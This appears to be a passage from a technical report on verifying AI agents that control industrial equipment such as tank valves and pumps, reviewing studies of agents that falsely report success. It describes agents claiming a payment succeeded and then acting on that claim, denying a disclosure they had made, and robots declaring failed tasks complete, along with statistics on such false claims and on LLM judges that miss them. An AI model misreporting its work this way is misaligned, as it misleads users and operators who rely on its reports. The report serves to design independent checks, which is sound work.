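The source of the readings matters more than the number of rules when defending against an intruder. An intruder can make a balance close if all its data comes from one PLC, but falsifying the balance is much harder if one term comes from an outside source. For example, the electricity supplier's meter shows whether the pump is drawing power, and a neighbouring utility may have its own meter on the pipe that feeds the tank. These readings may arrive late or include other equipment, so they are better at revealing a large, lasting falsification than a brief one.

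A worker can get the most direct evidence by inspecting the equipment itself. The screen on the cabinet beside the tank usually displays values from the same PLC, so it can show the same false reading. The worker should check the valve's stem, a mechanical gauge or the water itself, and report the result by telephone or radio rather than entering it in a database that the intruder may control.

Routine visits are a weak way to discover a falsification because they may not coincide with it. If someone visited the Norwegian dam once a week at a random hour, the chance of arriving during a given four-hour release would be 4/168, or about 2%. Visits are much more useful when another check has already raised a doubt, or just before a step that would be dangerous if the valve were not in the position shown on screen.

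## How AI agents misjudge the state they have changed

An AI agent can report the tank's inlet valve as closed when it is open, even if every instrument works and nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose the agent orders the valve, which takes 30 seconds to close, and then has to say whether the order worked. It can go wrong in four ways:

| Error | What the agent does | What would have shown the valve's state |
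|---|---|---|
| Trusting the reply | Takes "command accepted" to mean "valve closed" | The position feedback |
| Reading too early, or from a stale source | Reads the position after 2 seconds, or from a database that has stopped updating | A current reading, taken after the valve has had time to close |
| Never looking again | Reports the valve as closed without any reading after the command | Any later reading |
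| Looking but misreading | Receives "travelling" and a steady flow, and still reports the valve as closed | The readings it already has |

A plant can deal with a misleading reply or a reading taken too early by giving the agent better data and making it wait. But better data doesn't help an agent that never reads it or draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### A payment page that the agent didn't check

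One run can contain several of these errors. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore, describes an agent's attempt to book a flight in a test. The agent clicked "Pay", and the browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then said it could see a message confirming the payment. The next snapshot still showed the payment form with its "Pay" button. The agent clicked again, waited again without taking a snapshot, and claimed to see the reservation details. It then put two flights in the calendar, with a reservation number, and told the user the booking was complete.

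The calendar entries are the most worrying part for a plant, because the agent went from making a false statement to acting on it. An agent that wrongly treats the inlet valve as closed could likewise go on to the next step of a shutdown.

Another agent in the study, while handling a refund, told a customer about internal risk flags on the customer's account. It then noted that it had not revealed the flags, although its own previous message showed that it had.

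Baek and colleagues found such cases by reading a tenth of the runs and then searching others for similar behaviour. They don't report how often the error occurs or name the models, so the cases show only how it happens.

### Errors inherited from a digital twin

An agent in a plant may get its information through a digital twin, a software model of the equipment that is updated with incoming data. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Stuttgart, presents one such design. The twin describes the plant to the agent, including sensor readings, equipment states and what each component can do. It also provides services that turn the agent's output into commands, so the agent perceives the plant and acts on it through the same model.

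If the digital twin is wrong, the agent's plan will be wrong too. Suppose the twin lists a tank's drain valve as closed, but someone has left it open. The agent has to raise the water level from 1.5 metres to 2.5. It sets the inflow to 20 cubic metres an hour, which should raise the level in the 10-square-metre tank by 2 metres an hour and reach the target in 30 minutes. But water leaves through the drain at the same rate, so the level stays at 1.5 metres.

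Whether the agent can notice the problem depends on where the twin gets its level value. If the twin copies the level sensor, the agent can see after 6 minutes that the expected rise of 20 centimetres hasn't happened. If the twin calculates the level from the inflow and the valve positions, it will show the planned 2.5 metres after half an hour. The agent could then read the value correctly at the right moment and still report a false success. To prevent this, the twin has to label each value as measured or calculated, and the agent has to use the measured values to confirm the result.

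Rehearsing a plan in the digital twin doesn't help in this case, because the rehearsal also assumes that the drain is closed. The rehearsal and the final check can then both be wrong for the same reason.

This weakness follows from the design. Xia didn't measure how often a twin was wrong or how agents performed when it was, but lists dependence on the twin's quality as a limitation and says people still need to oversee the agents. All the systems in the thesis ran in laboratories, prototypes or simulations.

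The thesis's main control test could not have revealed an inherited error. It gave the agents 100 sequences of reported events and compared each command with a reference answer. A command that suited the report counted as correct, so questioning the report could not raise an agent's score. In one sample case, the reported event was a conveyor failing to move forward. The reference answer was to alert the supervisor, but the model ordered the conveyor to run backwards to clear a possible jam. If the conveyor had been running and only its sensor had failed, that command would have sent parts the wrong way. The models in the test, such as GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

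### Factory modules that falsely report success

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real plant conditions by testing agents on equipment that misreports. The small simulated factory has six modules around a hexagonal conveyor and produces plates with up to five wooden blocks on them. The agents call each module's functions through OPC UA, the industrial data-exchange standard.

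The researchers compared three arrangements. In one, a single agent controls every module. In another, an orchestrator runs the conveyor and delegates work to an agent at each module. In the third, the module agents are peers that message one another directly. The researchers tested each arrangement ten times on each of nine challenges.

Two of the challenges include a command that reports success but does nothing. In one, the assembly module confirms each insertion but places no blocks. The agents can discover this through the inspection module and switch to a second assembly module. In the other, a section of conveyor confirms a move but the plate stays where it was, so the agents have to send it round the other way. In a further challenge, every block in the first assembly module is defective, but there are no false replies.

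| Runs that delivered the order | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six more routine challenges | 60 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| All blocks in one module defective | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Assembly module falsely reports success | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Conveyor falsely reports success | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With false replies, the agents delivered 46 of 60 orders, compared with 179 of 180 in the routine challenges. Nobody had programmed them to handle these faults, yet in most runs they worked out that a confirmed action hadn't happened and worked around it. In the assembly case, they had a good independent check because the inspection module inspects the plate directly.

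When agents failed, they usually repeated the same actions. The orchestrator with the defective blocks kept cycling between assembly and inspection until its time ran out, without trying the other module. The single agent facing the conveyor fault retried at length, and even its successful runs took 59 to 88 tool calls for an order that needs 21. Repeating a command to a stuck conveyor is harmless in a simulation, but a plant agent should verify before it retries, because telling a dosing pump to add another 50 litres of acid is dangerous if the first 50 went in.

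Before each decision, software also gave the agents a summary of where every plate was and what the inspections had found. Without this summary, the single agent solved the conveyor fault in 2 of 10 runs instead of 4, and each of the other two fault challenges in 9 instead of 10. Köhle and colleagues call the summary critical for reliable fault diagnosis, but differences of one or two runs could easily be due to chance.

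The summary is in effect a small digital twin. It is unusually accurate because it updates when the simulation reports a state change, and the simulation tracks each plate's true position. In a real factory, a program that updated a plate's recorded position whenever the conveyor reported success would copy the conveyor's false reply into its records. The same software also hides any tool that cannot be used in the current state, so if the recorded state were wrong, it could hide the command the agent needs.

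The study used one model, Gemma4:31B, which is small enough to run on a single workstation graphics card. The simulation had no sensor noise or network delay. The study counted delivered orders rather than false claims of success, so rates of false claims have to come from other fields.

### False success in customer service

AI agents in customer service change bookings and orders, so their errors are only indirect evidence of how agents err in plants. A booking system normally changes at once and records exactly what changed, whereas a valve takes time to move and its feedback can be wrong, so a plant agent has more ways to be mistaken. But a plant also has alarms and repeated measurements that can show that the agent is wrong, which a customer service system may lack.

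In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program had already compared each run's final state with the state the task required, so the verdict did not depend on what the agent wrote.

Advani then sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the agent's closing message. Messages with a phrase such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as false success, while those with a phrase such as "I cannot", or a transfer to a human, counted as honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were ambiguous. A human reader checked a sample of 200 messages from the two clear groups and agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

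| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False success, share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failure, share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Ambiguous, share of failures | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| False success, share of all runs | about 10% | about 10% | 0.4% |

The 45% is the share of failed airline runs in which the agent claimed success. Someone who receives a claim of success doesn't yet know whether the run failed, so they need the share of such claims that are false. If every successful run also ended in a claim of success, that share was about 11% for airlines and 12% for retail.

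The models varied widely in how often they falsely claimed success after failing. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are for the previous generation.

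The second part of the study tested older agents, running on GPT-4o and its contemporaries, in AppWorld, which simulates apps for shopping, payments and email. Among failed runs in which the agent explicitly reported a status, 76% falsely claimed success. That figure is now out of date, but one pattern in the runs is still useful: agents that falsely claimed success often read data repeatedly without sending a command that could have changed anything. At a plant, operators could detect this kind of false claim from a log of the agent's commands, without checking the equipment.

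### Why the telecom result is not a controlled test

In the airline and retail tests, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom test, the simulated customer can also check the state, much as a worker at the tank can look at the valve while the agent works from the control room. False success accounts for nearly half of failures in the airline and retail tests, but 3% in the telecom test. The second observer may explain the difference, though this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

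Advani rightly presents this only as a hypothesis. The study had only one telecom domain, with 15 false successes, and it differed from the other two in more than the customer's role. Its tasks included troubleshooting devices rather than issuing refunds. Transfers to a human also count as honest failures, so a domain where agents readily hand over difficult cases would score well even if nobody checked anything.

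The wording of the messages could also have mattered, because the search phrases included refund amounts. But wording can't explain the whole difference, because the telecom share would still be only about 21% if every ambiguous telecom message were a false success. Something about the domain made false claims rarer, and the second observer is a plausible cause. To test this, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without the customer being able to check.

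### Language models as judges of success

Companies that can't check every result by hand often use a second language model to judge from the agent's transcript whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five models in this role and measured their performance with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

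The highest score for any judge was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. The same judge reached 0.632 when given the full task specification, which the agent had not seen. The judges seemed to respond to tone. Three of them rated failed runs as considerably more complete when the closing message was confident than when the agent admitted the failure.

Simple statistical classifiers trained on the wording of earlier runs scored about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. Advani also reports that such a classifier found 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs for review, while the best judge found 13%. This comparison is unfair because false successes were a much larger share of the judge's test runs. They made up 50% of the runs the classifier flagged and 58% of those the judge flagged, which implies overall rates of about 7% in the classifier's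 test runs and 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect monitor that flagged a tenth of the judge's test runs would find only about 22% of the false successes.

AUROC doesn't depend on that mix, so the classifier's lead of 0.83 to 0.64 still holds. But the lead nearly disappears in an unfamiliar field. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind recovered most of the loss. A plant would have to collect those examples first, and few operators would want to wait until they had 50 false successes.

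Baek and colleagues had better results with a model as judge. Their judge received the agent's tool calls and a list of narrow yes-or-no questions for each task. In one run, an agent sent a new employee a welcome email stating that the staff handbook was attached. The judge found no attachment in the tool call and marked the item as failed. The researchers say the judge generally caught such false claims, but they give no figure to compare with Advani's.

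Narrow questions may explain part of the difference. A judge can answer "Did the email include the handbook?" from the record of the tool call, but is more likely to answer "Was the task completed?" from a general impression. Even so, the record of a tool call for the inlet valve would show the judge the command but not whether the valve moved.

### Robots that fail in view of their own cameras

Robot tests resemble plants more closely because the agent has to change something physical. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents 30 handling tasks, such as setting up a row of dominoes or inserting a graphics card. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Both are recent, so age is less of a concern than with the customer-service data. *RUIBench* tested them through 13 interfaces that differed in the robot commands available. Reaching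 the goal did not end a run, so each agent had to decide when it had finished. A separate program determined success from the recorded movements.

The rates below come from simulation, though the tests also ran on a real robot arm. The first three rows cover all 30 tasks, with 390 runs per agent. The last two rows cover 23 tasks.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a claim of success | 94.6% | 91.8% |
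| Claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed runs that ended in a claim of success | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims whose failure a fresh judge recognised in the last images | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |

Between a fifth and a quarter of the agents' claims of success were false. Claude Code failed 117 times and claimed success in 96 of those runs, while Codex failed 110 times and claimed success in 78.

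Even agents that didn't take another look had received new images, because the software automatically sent the latest ones from all cameras after every reply that moved an arm. To test whether those images showed the failure, Bai and colleagues gave them to GPT-6 Astra in a fresh context, with the task's instructions but none of the agent's history. It recognised most of the failures. GPT-6 Astra was also the model that had made the false claims in the Codex runs.

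In one run, Codex reported that it had placed four dominoes in a chain and that one had fallen during handling, but it still ended the run as complete. The judge saw a domino lying flat and concluded that the chain could not topple as required. This is a clear example of the misreading error. Another camera would not have prevented it, because Codex had noticed the fallen domino but hadn't treated it as a failure.

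The judge also accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true successes and 98.7% of Codex's. For a judge that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it accepts, which gives 0.83 for Claude Code and 0.90 for Codex. Both are far above the 0.64 of Advani's best judge. The robot judge was a newer model, and it was given pictures of the result instead of a transcript in which the agent repeatedly claimed success. Its test was also easier, because the researchers left out six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune. They also left out one task that neither agent solved.

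If a quarter of an agent's claims are false, and a judge of this quality catches 70% of those and accepts 95% of the true ones, roughly one in ten accepted claims is still false. Having the same model check again in a fresh context is useful, but on a plant that check would need instruments that can contradict it. The second check also shares the model's blind spots, a problem known from pairs of human checkers.

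### Checking each action but not the task

Bai and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. After each grasp or placement, software used the robot's sensors and cameras to check whether the action had worked. One version reported the result to the agent, and another also retried failed actions. Each version ran 60 times. The checks agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements.

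| | Successful runs | Failed runs | False claims | Share of failures claimed as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Report | 44 | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Report and retry | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |

The number of false claims hardly changed, although the last column seems to show steady improvement. Compared with no check, it fell by one with reports and rose by one when the software also retried. The share fell in the last row mainly because there were more failures. There were too few runs for any of these differences to be reliable, and the safest reading is that the checks made little difference. Only 2 of 32 attempts to correct a failed grasp succeeded.

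The same share can also make an improvement look like a decline. When Claude Code returned to the model after every movement, it failed in 38 of 90 runs and falsely claimed success in 27 of them, or 71%. When it could write short programs that combined several movements and observations, it failed in 22 runs and falsely claimed success in 19, or 86%. Claude Code therefore made fewer false claims when it could write programs, although each failure was more likely to end in one. A plant that tracks this share should also track the number of false claims.

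Checking each action accurately is not enough, because a task can fail even when every action succeeds. A robot can grasp and place each domino correctly but space them too far apart to knock one another over. An agent told to stop the water rising in the tank might close the inlet valve and confirm that it is closed with a working position switch. If a second pipe also feeds the tank, the water will keep rising, and the agent can detect this only by checking the level.

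## Verifying an AI agent's change before, during and after it

An agent that closes the inlet valve and then judges its own work can be wrong about the state of both the valve and the water. A plant can instead leave that judgement to a verifier, a conventional program between the agent and the controller that passes on only orders meeting fixed conditions and checks the results against instruments. The agent can still choose a bad action, but the verifier decides whether the action succeeded.

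### The sequence for one order

1. **Read the current state.** The verifier reads the equipment's position and the related flows, levels and modes. It stops if a value it needs is stale or has a bad quality flag.
2. **Test the preconditions.** For example, the drain must be closed before filling starts, and nobody may have locked the valve or forced its signal.
3. **Check limits** on the value ordered and on how fast it may change.
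4. **Get a person's approval** if the order needs it, then repeat the first two steps, because the plant may have changed while the person was deciding.
5. **Send one order**, with a number and an expiry time.
6. **Watch and wait.** The device should leave its old position within seconds, and no other device should move unexpectedly. The wait lasts at least as long as the controller's travel timer.
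7. **Test the postcondition** using at least one signal that the agent cannot write.
8. **Return a verdict** of confirmed, contradicted or unknown.
9. **Continue, hold or go to a safe state.** Only "confirmed" normally releases the next order.

If an agent can write to the data point that the test reads, it can make the test pass without moving anything. When the agent changes a setting, the test should read the value back from the controller and check for an effect on the process.

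"Confirmed" means that fresh readings satisfy the postcondition and would have looked different if the action had failed. "Contradicted" means that a fresh reading conflicts with the postcondition. Everything else is "unknown", including a lost link and a reading that is consistent with both success and failure. After an "unknown", the verifier may repeat the reading any number of times, but it shouldn't send the order again just because the result is unknown.

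Holding means sending no further commands and leaving the equipment as it is. That is fine for a stopped pump, but a pump left running into a tank of unknown level could make it overflow. Engineers therefore have to choose the response to each failed step in advance, and conventional control logic should carry it out without waiting for the agent.

The verifier also updates the plant's record, which the agent has no permission to change. Each entry should keep the order, the indicated position, the other evidence, the verdict and the time in separate fields. If there were only one field, someone reading "closed" could not tell which of these it came from.

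### Filling a tank after cleaning

Suppose an agent has to refill the 10-square-metre tank after cleaning, while about 0.8 metres of rinse water is still draining from it. The agent plans to close the drain valve, open the feed valve and start the feed pump. The drain pipe has a flow meter whose readings reach the verifier by a different route from the signals of the valve's position switches.

| | Close the drain valve | Open the feed valve | Start the feed pump |
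|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Pump stopped; no lock or tag; at least 0.5 m of water in the tank | Drain confirmed closed; pump stopped | Drain confirmed closed; feed valve indicated open; a person approves |
| During | "Open" switch goes off within 5 s | "Closed" switch goes off within 5 s | Motor current rises, then settles |
| After | "Closed" switch on within 36 s; drain flow below 0.5 m³/h after 60 s | "Open" switch on within 36 s | Feed flow near 20 m³/h within 10 s; level up about 20 cm after 6 min |
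| If not confirmed | Hold | Hold | Stop the pump |

The verifier sends the close order at 14:00:00. At 14:00:30 the "closed" switch comes on, the PLC stops the motor, and no discrepancy alarm sounds. At 14:01:00 the drain meter still reads 3 cubic metres an hour.

The verdict is "contradicted", and the record now reads "ordered closed 14:00:00, indicated closed, drain flow 3 m³/h, not confirmed". If the agent asks to open the feed valve anyway, the verifier rejects the request because the drain must first be confirmed closed. This rule has to be in the verifier's code because the agent could misread an instruction in its prompt.

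Sending "close" again would probably do nothing, because the switch already reads closed and the controller may report success without running the motor. It would be more useful for a worker to check the valve and the drain outlet. If the outlet is dry, the flow meter is wrong. If water is running, the switch may have tripped early or grit may be holding the disc off its seat.

Suppose the worker clears some grit and the flow falls to zero. The tank still holds about 0.7 metres of water pressing on the valve, so zero flow is good evidence that the valve is closed. If the tank were empty, the flow would be zero even with the valve open, and the verdict would have to be "unknown". This is why the precondition requires 0.5 metres of water.

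No water can flow through the feed valve until the pump starts, so before then the verifier can confirm only that the valve's switch indicates "open". The engineers in this example accept that because the pump can run against a closed valve for a few seconds without damage. The pump's first 10 seconds of running then test the feed valve as well. If no flow appears, the verifier stops the pump, much as the operators at Browns Ferry did by hand after 110 seconds.

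The verifier can crash too. One protection is a timer in the PLC that stops the pump unless the verifier renews permission every 30 seconds. It is usually safer to keep a cooling pump running, so its timer should hand control to conventional automation instead of stopping the pump.

Without the flow check, the agent would have taken about 60 minutes instead of 51 to fill the tank and would have lost 3 cubic metres of water. Losing water is a nuisance, but if the feed were a chemical and the drain led to a river, the same sequence would cause a spill.

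### Limits on what an agent may order

Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report, recommends checking AI-generated setpoints against equipment specifications in the way that control systems already check an operator's entries. According to Help Net Security, he also recommends further checks between the AI and the controller. Applied to the tank's level control, with invented limits, they might work like this:

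| Hoffman's check | Order from the agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reject values outside equipment limits | Level setpoint of 3.6 m, when the limit is 3.4 m | Refuse |
| Cap how fast values can change | Setpoint from 3.0 m to 2.5 m, when the cap is 0.1 m in 10 minutes | Spread the change over 50 minutes |
| Flag values outside the normal range | Setpoint of 3.2 m, when the normal range is 2.0–3.0 m | Alert an operator |
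| Require sign-off on safety-related changes | High-level alarm from 3.5 m to 3.9 m | Wait for a person |

The cap has to limit the total change over a set period. If it only limited each order to 0.1 metres, an agent could move the setpoint by a metre in a minute by issuing ten orders.

These checks need few resources and don't depend on how the agent reached its decision. But a setpoint of 2.5 metres still passes every check if the agent sends it to the wrong tank. Checking limits also doesn't show whether the equipment carried out the command.

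The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies adds measures for after an order is issued. It warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is changing control logic, it advises owners to use safety thresholds, alternative sensors or state changes as points where a person can step in. It also advises them to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control if the AI's output becomes unsafe or too poor, and to log the AI under a separate identity from people and other machines. The guidance is voluntary. It doesn't give numerical thresholds or a procedure for testing a single command, so each plant has to work those out.

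### Verifying before retrying

When an agent receives no reply to a command, the command may have failed, or it may have worked and only the reply was lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a software wrapper for this situation. After an ambiguous reply, such as a time-out, the wrapper waits and checks whether the action's intended result is already in place. The check can return true, false or unknown, and the wrapper repeats the action only if the result is false. Each action also carries an idempotency key, a code that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it.

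The study used simulated office software and one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulation injected time-outs, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. At the high fault level, the probability of a time-out was 35%. Each figure below comes from 25 runs and compares an agent that simply retried with one that used the wrapper.

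| Fault level | Customer task: success | Customer task: runs with duplicates | Invoice task: success | Invoice task: runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

Duplicates fall sharply in every row, although the numbers are small. Two of the six reductions narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold, contrary to the paper's statement that all are significant. Even 25 successes in 25 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 11%. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the researchers told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. A capable agent without those instructions might do better.

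In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared three versions at the medium fault level. Retrying without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking without retrying in 80%, and checking before a retry in 72%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but adding retries to checking had no visible benefit. That is encouraging for a plant, where the cautious response to a failed command is often to stop and ask someone.

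Each of the three success rates adds up to exactly 100% with its duplicate rate (42%, 20% and 28%), as if every run with a duplicate was counted as a failure. The main comparison must have used a different rule, since the wrapped agent reached 100% success there with duplicates in 20% of runs. The duplicate counts are therefore easier to interpret than the success rates.

A more serious weakness for equipment is that the wrapper in the printed algorithm returns success without checking anything if the tool replies "success". The researchers list partly completed actions that return a success code among the faults, but the verifier would never examine those. The algorithm would also have accepted the conveyor's false replies in the factory simulation. In a plant, the verifier has to run after every order, including those that seem to have worked.

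The algorithm also returns only success or failure, so if the check is still at "unknown" when the allowed attempts run out, the agent receives "failure". If a valve has closed but the check couldn't confirm it, the agent is told that the valve failed to close and may try something else, such as shutting a second valve.

### "Set to closed" and "move 5% further"

A command that specifies an end state, such as "set to closed", is normally safe to repeat because the second copy changes nothing. Repeating a command that specifies a change from the current position, such as "open 5% further", moves the valve again. If a valve that is 40% open carries out this command but the reply is lost, a retry leaves it 50% open instead of 45%.

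The verifier can convert many relative orders into absolute ones:

| Unsafe to repeat | Safer form |
|---|---|
| Open the valve 5% further | Open the valve to 45% |
| Add 50 litres of acid | Dose until the total on the meter reads 1,250 litres |
| Switch the pump over | Set the pump to "running" |

The acid order is safe only while the meter works and nobody resets its total. If someone resets the total to zero between the two copies of the order, the second copy becomes an order for 1,250 litres, so the dosing controller also needs a limit on the size of a single dose.

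Even a "set to closed" command can do harm if it arrives late. Suppose a close command gets stuck in a queue when the radio link fails, and an operator then decides the valve should stay open. When the link returns, the old command closes the valve. An expiry time of, say, 10 seconds prevents this. Repeated commands can also strain the motor if the valve's disc is jammed, so the verifier needs a limit on attempts.

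A PLC can provide the equivalent of an idempotency key by storing the number of the last order it carried out and ignoring any order with the same number. An engineer would usually have to add this to the program. An order should keep its number on a retry. Mansoor and colleagues derive their key partly from the time, so an agent that repeats a request later could get a new key and have the request carried out twice. This might explain some of the remaining duplicates in their tests, but they don't report the cause.

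### Rehearsing an action in simulation

Several research designs simulate a command before sending it to the equipment. The language model proposes an action, a digital twin simulates it, and conventional software checks the outcome. If the outcome breaks a limit, the software sends the model the reason and asks for another proposal. After a set number of failed attempts, a fixed safety routine or a person takes over.

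*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested this in two ways. In one test, the model had to find a permitted route from a fault to normal operation on randomly generated maps of 4 to 25 operating states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found one within five corrections, while a small Llama model often didn't. An ordinary search algorithm finds the shortest route on such maps every time, so the result shows that the correction loop works, but not that the task needs a language model.

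In the other test, the controller had to keep the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters, one cooled by a fan, at a target. On the hardware, GPT-3.5 had a mean error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a standard PID controller, the kind that runs most industrial loops. On the digital twin, the errors were 0.62 degrees for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for the PID controller. These models are now old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current ones.

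The timing problem is likely to last longer. On the hardware, the model took 34 seconds on average to reach a decision, and up to 73. Meanwhile the heaters stayed on and the temperature changed, so when the software requested a correction, the readings no longer matched the state the model had planned for. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute many of the extra corrections to this mismatch. On the twin, where they could pause the heaters, a decision took 12 seconds.

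The study also shows why a language model's forecast is a weak substitute for a simulation. In one example, the physical equations predicted a rise of 0.5 degrees over 27 seconds, while the language model predicted 3.7 degrees.

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, June 2026) extended the design to two simulated process units. One mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth, using a main pump and a bypass pump. The other is a stirred chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. The agents received a description of the fault and a map of the plant's equipment, states and limits. They chose the mixing unit's next operating state and which of its valves and pumps to switch on. They also chose new setpoints for the reactor's temperature, level and inflow, which ordinary PID controllers then tracked.

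| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: failed pump, blockage or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper gives totals of 60 of 60 and 51 of 60 for the mixing unit. The unit's five faults account for only 50 runs per model, so the totals probably include ten fault-free runs. Mean run times ranged from 33 to 52 seconds, depending on the plant and model.

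In the reactor tests, a run counted as a failure if the software rejected every proposal and the fixed safety routine took over. A low score therefore means that the model was unhelpful, not that it harmed the reactor. For example, when a cooling surface is fouled, the temperature can keep rising even with the cooling valve fully open. Asking for a lower temperature then achieves nothing, as the simulation shows. A successful proposal reduces the inflow, which makes the reaction produce less heat but also lowers output.

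*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, by Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), separates simulation from a less computationally intensive check of names and permitted states. The check catches an order to a valve that doesn't exist or a jump to a forbidden operating state, but only simulation can detect that a cooling valve has no capacity left. It makes sense to run both, starting with the check.

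### A rehearsal that starts from the wrong state

The simulation's verdict depends on the state from which it starts. In the tutorial's notation, the verdict is

*z* = *V*(*x*, *a*, *K*, *M*),

where *x* is the plant's state, *a* the proposed action, *K* the stored knowledge of the plant and *M* the model. The formula treats *x* as known. In practice the software has only a recorded or indicated state, which can be wrong, as with the digital twin that listed an open drain as closed.

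Suppose the tank's level is 2.0 metres and its outlet has no flow meter. In the record, the outlet valve is open and passing 15 cubic metres an hour, but someone has closed the valve. An agent proposes an inflow of 20 cubic metres an hour for one hour.

| | Recorded state: outlet open | Actual state: outlet closed |
|---|---|---|
| Net inflow | 5 m³/h | 20 m³/h |
| Level after 6 minutes | 2.05 m | 2.20 m |
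| Level after 30 minutes | 2.25 m | 3.00 m |
| Level after 1 hour | 2.50 m | 4.00 m |

The simulation predicts a water level of 2.5 metres and approves the action. In the real tank, the water passes the high-level alarm at 3.5 metres after 45 minutes.

Before anyone approves the order, the verifier can test the recorded starting state by running the model over the recent past. If no water entered during the last 10 minutes and the outlet was open, the level should have fallen by 25 centimetres. If the level stayed steady, the record is wrong.

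It can also simulate both positions of a valve whose position is uncertain and approve only actions that are safe in both. Here that would allow 30 minutes of filling, followed by a new measurement. Each additional uncertain valve doubles the number of combinations, so this is practical for a few valves but not for a whole plant.

A third protection, recommended in the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues, is to compare the predicted course with the actual one during a long action. After 6 minutes, the level would be 15 centimetres above the prediction. This difference is far larger than the sensor's error, so the verifier could stop the inflow at 2.2 metres.

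The published tests don't measure how well these protections work. In the tutorial's version of the reactor, the simulated plant also serves as its own digital twin, so the two can't differ. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes a representative twin and can check actions only against faults modelled in advance. They also told their agents which fault had occurred, so in the faulty-sensor test the agents didn't have to work out whether the sensor or the equipment was wrong, which is often the hardest question for an operator.

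### Whether a language model should be able to write at all

One reason to keep language models out of direct control is that they may add little. In the heater test, a conventional controller was faster, cheaper and more accurate. A model can also fabricate a plausible reading or explanation, which is one reason CISA gives for keeping language models away from safety decisions. An intruder could also use the agent's write access to the equipment. Without that access, a model's mistake or manipulated text in a maintenance log can't move a valve unless a person acts on it.

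Supporters of bounded writing point to facilities that are hard to operate by hand. *Osprey* (2025) describes an agent system for particle accelerators and similar machines, which can have tens of thousands to millions of control channels. The system detects which parts of a plan would write to hardware. According to the *Osprey Framework Documentation*, it also checks setpoints against the facility's own limits and lets an operator review the whole plan before anything runs.

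*Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source* reports that a related system, an agent in that accelerator's control room, carried out a multi-stage physics experiment on the real machine. The agent's work ranged from analysing old data to controlling hardware in real time, with human approval built in. This is stronger evidence of feasibility than a simulation, but one successful experiment doesn't show how often the agent would fail. In a talk on Osprey, Hellert (2026) describes operational risk as high and says developers get few opportunities to work on production machines.

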